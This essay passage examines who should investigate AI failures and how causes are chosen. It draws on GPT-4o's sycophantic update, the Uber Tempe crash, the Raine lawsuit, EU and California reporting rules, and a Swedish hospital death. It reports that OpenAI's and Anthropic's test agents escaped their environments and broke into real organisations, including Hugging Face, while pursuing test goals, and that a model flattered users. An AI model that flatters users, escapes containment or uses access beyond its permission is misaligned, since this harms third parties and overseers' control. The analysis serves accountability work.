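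The two explanations answer different questions, so they don't conflict. The first explains why the model flattered people rather than giving balanced answers, and the second adds why OpenAI released that model rather than holding it back. The promised repairs changed accordingly. At first OpenAI mainly promised better training, system prompts and safeguards, along with more testing by users. After the second explanation, it also promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when other measurements looked good.

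Willison (2025), a software developer who had criticised the first account as "relatively thin", welcomed the second and compared it to a good report on a service outage. The second account counts in favour of self-investigation, because it disclosed that OpenAI had overruled its testers, which nobody outside the company could have known. If OpenAI had published only the first post, the record would have included the mistake in training and omitted the mistake of overruling the testers.

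The claims about training are less certain than the claims about the launch. OpenAI called them an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It didn't report retraining the model with one change left out, which would have shown whether the failure needed all of the changes or whether the thumbs-up reward was enough. Outsiders couldn't run that experiment because they didn't have the rewards or the data. The goblin inquiry a year later didn't report such an experiment either.

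### A death in Tempe

An Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The case is useful because several public bodies with different jobs examined it. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent American agency that investigates transport accidents.

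Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, which at 45 mph put it about 110 metres away. But it never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency once a crash was unavoidable, and relied on the operator in the driver's seat to step in. The operator was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact.

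The NTSB also criticised several of Uber's earlier decisions. Uber had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. It had reduced the crew from two people to one. It could check recordings of its operators to see whether they followed the rules, but rarely did.

Congress requires the NTSB to determine the probable cause of an accident, so its board had to select. It chose the operator's failure to watch the road and the car's automation, which it put down to her looking at her phone throughout the trip. It listed everything else as contributing:

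- Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which the NTSB traced to an inadequate safety culture
- Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs
- Arizona's insufficient oversight of tests of automated vehicles.

The operator's distraction probably passes the "but for" test, since the NTSB found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But some of Uber's decisions may pass it too. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that Volvo's system was better able to detect a pedestrian in those conditions. So there must be a further reason to choose the operator's distraction as the cause. She had broken a rule against using a phone, and people tend to pick rule violations as causes. She was also the last safeguard before the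 impact.

However, the NTSB called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency to relax when a machine nearly always works. According to Landsberg, she had completed the same trip 73 times without a crash and glanced at her phone 23 times in the last three minutes. If most people would eventually stop paying attention in that job, replacing the operator would not have made the next car much safer.

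The NTSB named a person as the probable cause but addressed its recommendations only to organisations. Two went to the federal road safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to an association of state motor vehicle officials and one to Uber. Several mention inattentive operators, but in those the board asks companies and governments to plan for inattention rather than asking operators to concentrate. It would make little sense to address a national safety recommendation to one driver, but that is also a reason to doubt that "probable cause" was the most useful label for what she did.

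The NTSB does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its accident reports in lawsuits for damages. Assigning blame was the prosecutors' job. The local county attorney's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the charging decision to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of another Arizona county. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but gave no reasons. Clearing Uber removed the conflict of interest, so she returned the case to the local office. She also recommended that an expert establish what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen that night".

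That left the operator as the person prosecutors might charge. They charged her with negligent homicide in 2020, according to Reuters' *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

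Polk made the decision about Uber more than eight months before the NTSB published its findings on the company's safety culture. Those findings might not have changed the outcome, because a company can contribute to a death without committing a crime. But without the reasons for the decision, we can't tell whether Polk thought that Uber's choices hadn't caused the death, that they weren't criminal, or that nobody could prove the case. "No basis for criminal liability" could mean any of these, so it would be a mistake to read it as a finding about causation.

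### Two tests in court

Civil courts usually separate two questions about causation. The first, cause in fact, is whether the defendant's conduct made a difference, which courts normally decide with the "but for" test. The second, proximate cause, is whether the conduct and the harm are connected closely enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible, which often depends on whether the harm was foreseeable. Cause in fact is roughly causal relevance, while proximate cause is a kind of causal selection that includes a judgment about responsibility.

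The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in California that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and that the company rushed the safety testing of GPT-4o. In November 2025, OpenAI denied that it had caused his death. It argued that he had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had repeatedly directed him to seek help, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use.

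The argument about his earlier risk mainly concerns cause in fact, because it suggests that he might have died anyway. The argument about the terms of use is more about responsibility. Even if the chatbot's answers made a difference, OpenAI can say that he used it in a way the company had forbidden. His parents can reply that a developer should foresee that a distressed teenager will break such rules. Examining the model's activations could not settle this dispute over responsibility.

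California juries ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm, not only whether the harm would have happened without it. This lets them deal with cases where either of two causes would have been enough. A court can order a company to hand over internal documents, such as records of its safety tests. But it considers only the people and claims in front of it, and if the parties settle, no jury decides what the cause was.

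### What developers have to report

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of models that could pose systemic risks, in practice the most capable ones, must report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The article that sets this requirement doesn't mention root causes.

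The general-purpose AI code of practice is a voluntary document that developers can sign and follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories agree to report the chain of events that led to a serious incident and to provide "a root cause analysis" that describes the model's outputs and "the factors that contributed to their generation", including the inputs and any safeguards that failed. The first report is due within two to fifteen days, depending on the type of harm, and developers add information in later reports.

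The code calls for a root cause analysis but describes a list of contributing factors, two ideas that hospitals have had trouble separating. The list would be more useful, since nobody has to rank its entries, but the developer still decides where it ends. The code's two examples, inputs and safeguards, are both close to the harmful output. A reward or a hurried launch could also count as a contributing factor, but the code doesn't specifically call for either.

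California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. Developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved internal use of the model, but they don't have to give a cause.

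The law's definition of an incident is also narrow. It covers events such as a loss of control that injures somebody, or a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The pharmacy's wrong dose would not qualify, even if the customer died, so a state official would learn nothing from these reports about why models give wrong doses.

### Agents outside their test environments

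The first big test of the EU rules concerns two sets of incidents from 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026).

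The companies emphasised different factors in their explanations. Anthropic blamed a configuration error that had left the test models connected to the internet, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing*. OpenAI said its models' actions came from attempts to complete cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

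The first explanation covers how models could reach real systems when the company meant to confine them. The second covers why the models attacked those systems. An incident of this kind presumably needs both a way out and a model that keeps pursuing the test's goal once it is outside. Naming the configuration error as the cause suggests a simple repair, correcting the settings, but leaves open whether a more cautious model would have stopped when it reached somebody else's computers.

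Anthropic apparently changed more than its settings in response. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in an incident database, mentions a temporary halt in training and organisational changes. The entry is weak evidence because an AI wrote it. If the entry is right, the company fixed more than the cause it had named, as the NTSB recommended in the Tempe case.

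By late July, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report about the attack on its systems, while OpenAI had offered seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Hugging Face had its own logs, so OpenAI was not the only source of facts. But when a chatbot gives a customer a wrong dose, the customer has at most a copy of the conversation.

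OpenAI published a full technical report in August. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, published a 91-page analysis that OpenAI had requested. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, and that the company didn't discover the breach until a week after it happened.

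Those dates worked as a stop rule. Many of the key events fell within that week, so the choice wasn't unreasonable. But the Axios headline refers to warning signs that OpenAI saw weeks before the breach. If the company could have prevented the attack by acting on them, its failure to do so is a cause that METR and Redwood had no mandate to investigate. OpenAI's own report covers the earlier period, but the company left that period out of the part that outsiders checked.

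The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post that relays reporting by Euronews. In early December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

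The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, and can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. But the Act exempts research, and both sets of incidents happened during testing, so legal experts doubt that it applies. Stanciuc reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The description of the cause may affect whether the Commission has a case. "A test was wrongly configured" sounds like an event within research, while "the company didn't properly assess the risk that its tests posed to others" sounds like a breach of a duty under the Act. Both could be true of the same incident, but the companies have good reason to prefer the first description and a regulator has good reason to prefer the second.

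### Does another investigator find another cause?

*One event, three investigations* (Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson, 2017) tested whether several investigators with different jobs would together give a fuller picture of a death at a Swedish university hospital. A heart patient was recovering from surgery when her intensive care unit ran short of beds, and doctors moved her to another unit for the night. A nurse found her lifeless a few hours later. The monitoring equipment had not raised the right alarm, partly because staff hadn't recorded on it that she had a pacemaker.

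Three bodies investigated, with very different resources:

| Investigator | Time taken | Length of report | Causes it named |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital | 4 months | 14 pages | 4 |
| The health care regulator | 24 months | 18 pages | None of its own |
| The independent accident authority | 33 months | 81 pages | 4 |

The regulator's job was to review the hospital's investigation, so it added no causes. The accident authority's four causes were much like the hospital's. Both lists began with the poor handover between staff and included how the staff used the monitoring equipment. Every cause on either list arose inside the hospital, in the roughly six hours between the transfer and the death. Nobody named the general shortage of intensive care beds in Sweden, or asked why a patient needed different monitoring equipment after moving between two units of one hospital.

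The accident authority found 17 incident reports about cardiac monitoring in the same unit from 2006 to 2012, and noted that the equipment's manual was 366 pages long. It accepted the manufacturer's conclusion that the machine had no fault, but Wrigstad and colleagues think it should have examined how staff and machine worked together.

They suggest that one reason for the agreement is that the hospital's report becomes the main source for everyone who investigates later. This would be a greater problem with AI, where the developer usually writes the first account and owns the evidence. Another reason may be that all three bodies assumed the death came from a departure from correct practice, so they looked for one.

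This is a single case, and Wrigstad and colleagues start from the view that investigators choose causes rather than discover them. Causes close to the event can also be the right ones to fix. But the case is evidence that independence and 29 extra months don't guarantee a different list of causes. As in Tempe, the independent body's recommendations addressed problems further from the event than the causes it listed. Here, it asked the regulator to make sure the hospital had a proper safety management system.

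### Who should investigate an AI failure?

These cases allow a rough comparison of the candidates. The last column is partly inference, because a few cases can't show what each kind of investigator usually does.

| Investigator | Purpose | Access | Incentives | Causes it tends to name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Repair the product and keep users' trust | Everything it has recorded | Wants a working product, but also wants to avoid costly repairs and lawsuits | Settings, data and rewards that it can change |
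| Evaluators whom the developer invites | Check the developer's account | Whatever the developer allows | Need a reputation for honesty, and also the next invitation | What the models did within the agreed scope |
| An independent safety body | Prevent a repeat | Whatever the law lets it demand | Has no product to defend, but depends on the industry's expertise | A lapse close to the harm, with organisational factors behind it |
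| A regulator | Enforce legal duties | Formal requests, backed by fines | Has to show that its rules work | Breaches of those duties |
| A court | Decide guilt or compensation | Evidence that the parties obtain and present | Each side argues for the cause that suits it | The conduct of whoever is on trial |

Leaving the inquiry to the developer has advantages that critics sometimes underrate. Its engineers know how the model was built, and only they can easily repeat a training run with one reward removed. They can also act quickly. For example, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt within about two days of completing the sycophantic update's release, whereas the NTSB's Tempe investigation took 20 months and the Swedish authority's took 33. By then, a developer would probably have replaced the model several times.

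Confidentiality matters too, because a detailed public account of how agents broke into a company could help someone repeat the attack. Engineers may also speak more openly to colleagues than to a regulator that can fine their employer. Developers do sometimes publish causes that embarrass them, as OpenAI did when it admitted overruling its testers.

Those advantages help the developer find causes and repair them quickly, but they don't give it special insight into which cause the public ought to hear about. The developer also has the most to lose from the answer. For example, only Anthropic could have reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs, but it did so after a competitor's disclosure, and outsiders know what it found mainly because it chose to tell them.

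Inviting outside evaluators helps if they can set their own scope. METR and Redwood produced a long analysis with access that few outsiders get, but OpenAI chose the week they analyzed. A better agreement would let evaluators ask for earlier records whenever their evidence gave them reason to, and would require the company to publish any refusal.

An independent body with legal powers could investigate without being invited. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which began work in October 2023, is one model. Its investigators can enter premises and demand documents, but the law that created it keeps them from assessing blame and protects most of what witnesses tell them. NHS England also asks hospitals to separate learning from blame, but this model goes further because the investigators don't work for the organisation they are investigating. The arrangement isn't secure,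 because in 2025 the British government announced plans to move the body into the Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals.

Besides a right to documents, an AI version of the NTSB would need the means to rerun a model, and perhaps retrain it, to test whether a reward caused a failure. That would take either a great deal of computing power or the developer's help. The NTSB similarly depends on companies for help, and it deals with this by making them parties to its investigations. Uber and Arizona's transport department were both parties in the Tempe case, and the NTSB still named both as contributors. Cooperating with investigators therefore doesn't always keep a party from being named, although we can't know what the NTSB would have written about Uber if it hadn't cooperated.

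Regulators and courts can force a company to answer, which voluntary evaluators can't. But a company facing a fine or a lawsuit will have its lawyers read every sentence about causes before it goes out. Regulators and courts also aren't mainly trying to learn. If a failure breaks no rule and nobody sues, they may never look at it, however likely it is to happen again.

One sensible approach is to have different people establish causal relevance and select the cause. The developer is usually best placed to establish relevance, by changing one factor at a time and counting the failures. Somebody else should choose the contrast, decide how far back the inquiry goes and check a sample of the experiments. In the pharmacy case, the developer could run the chatbot a thousand times with the leaflet corrected and a thousand times with the old rewards replaced. But an outsider should decide whether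 to also investigate why the chatbot gave any dose without a pharmacist, because neither the developer nor the pharmacy has much reason to raise it.
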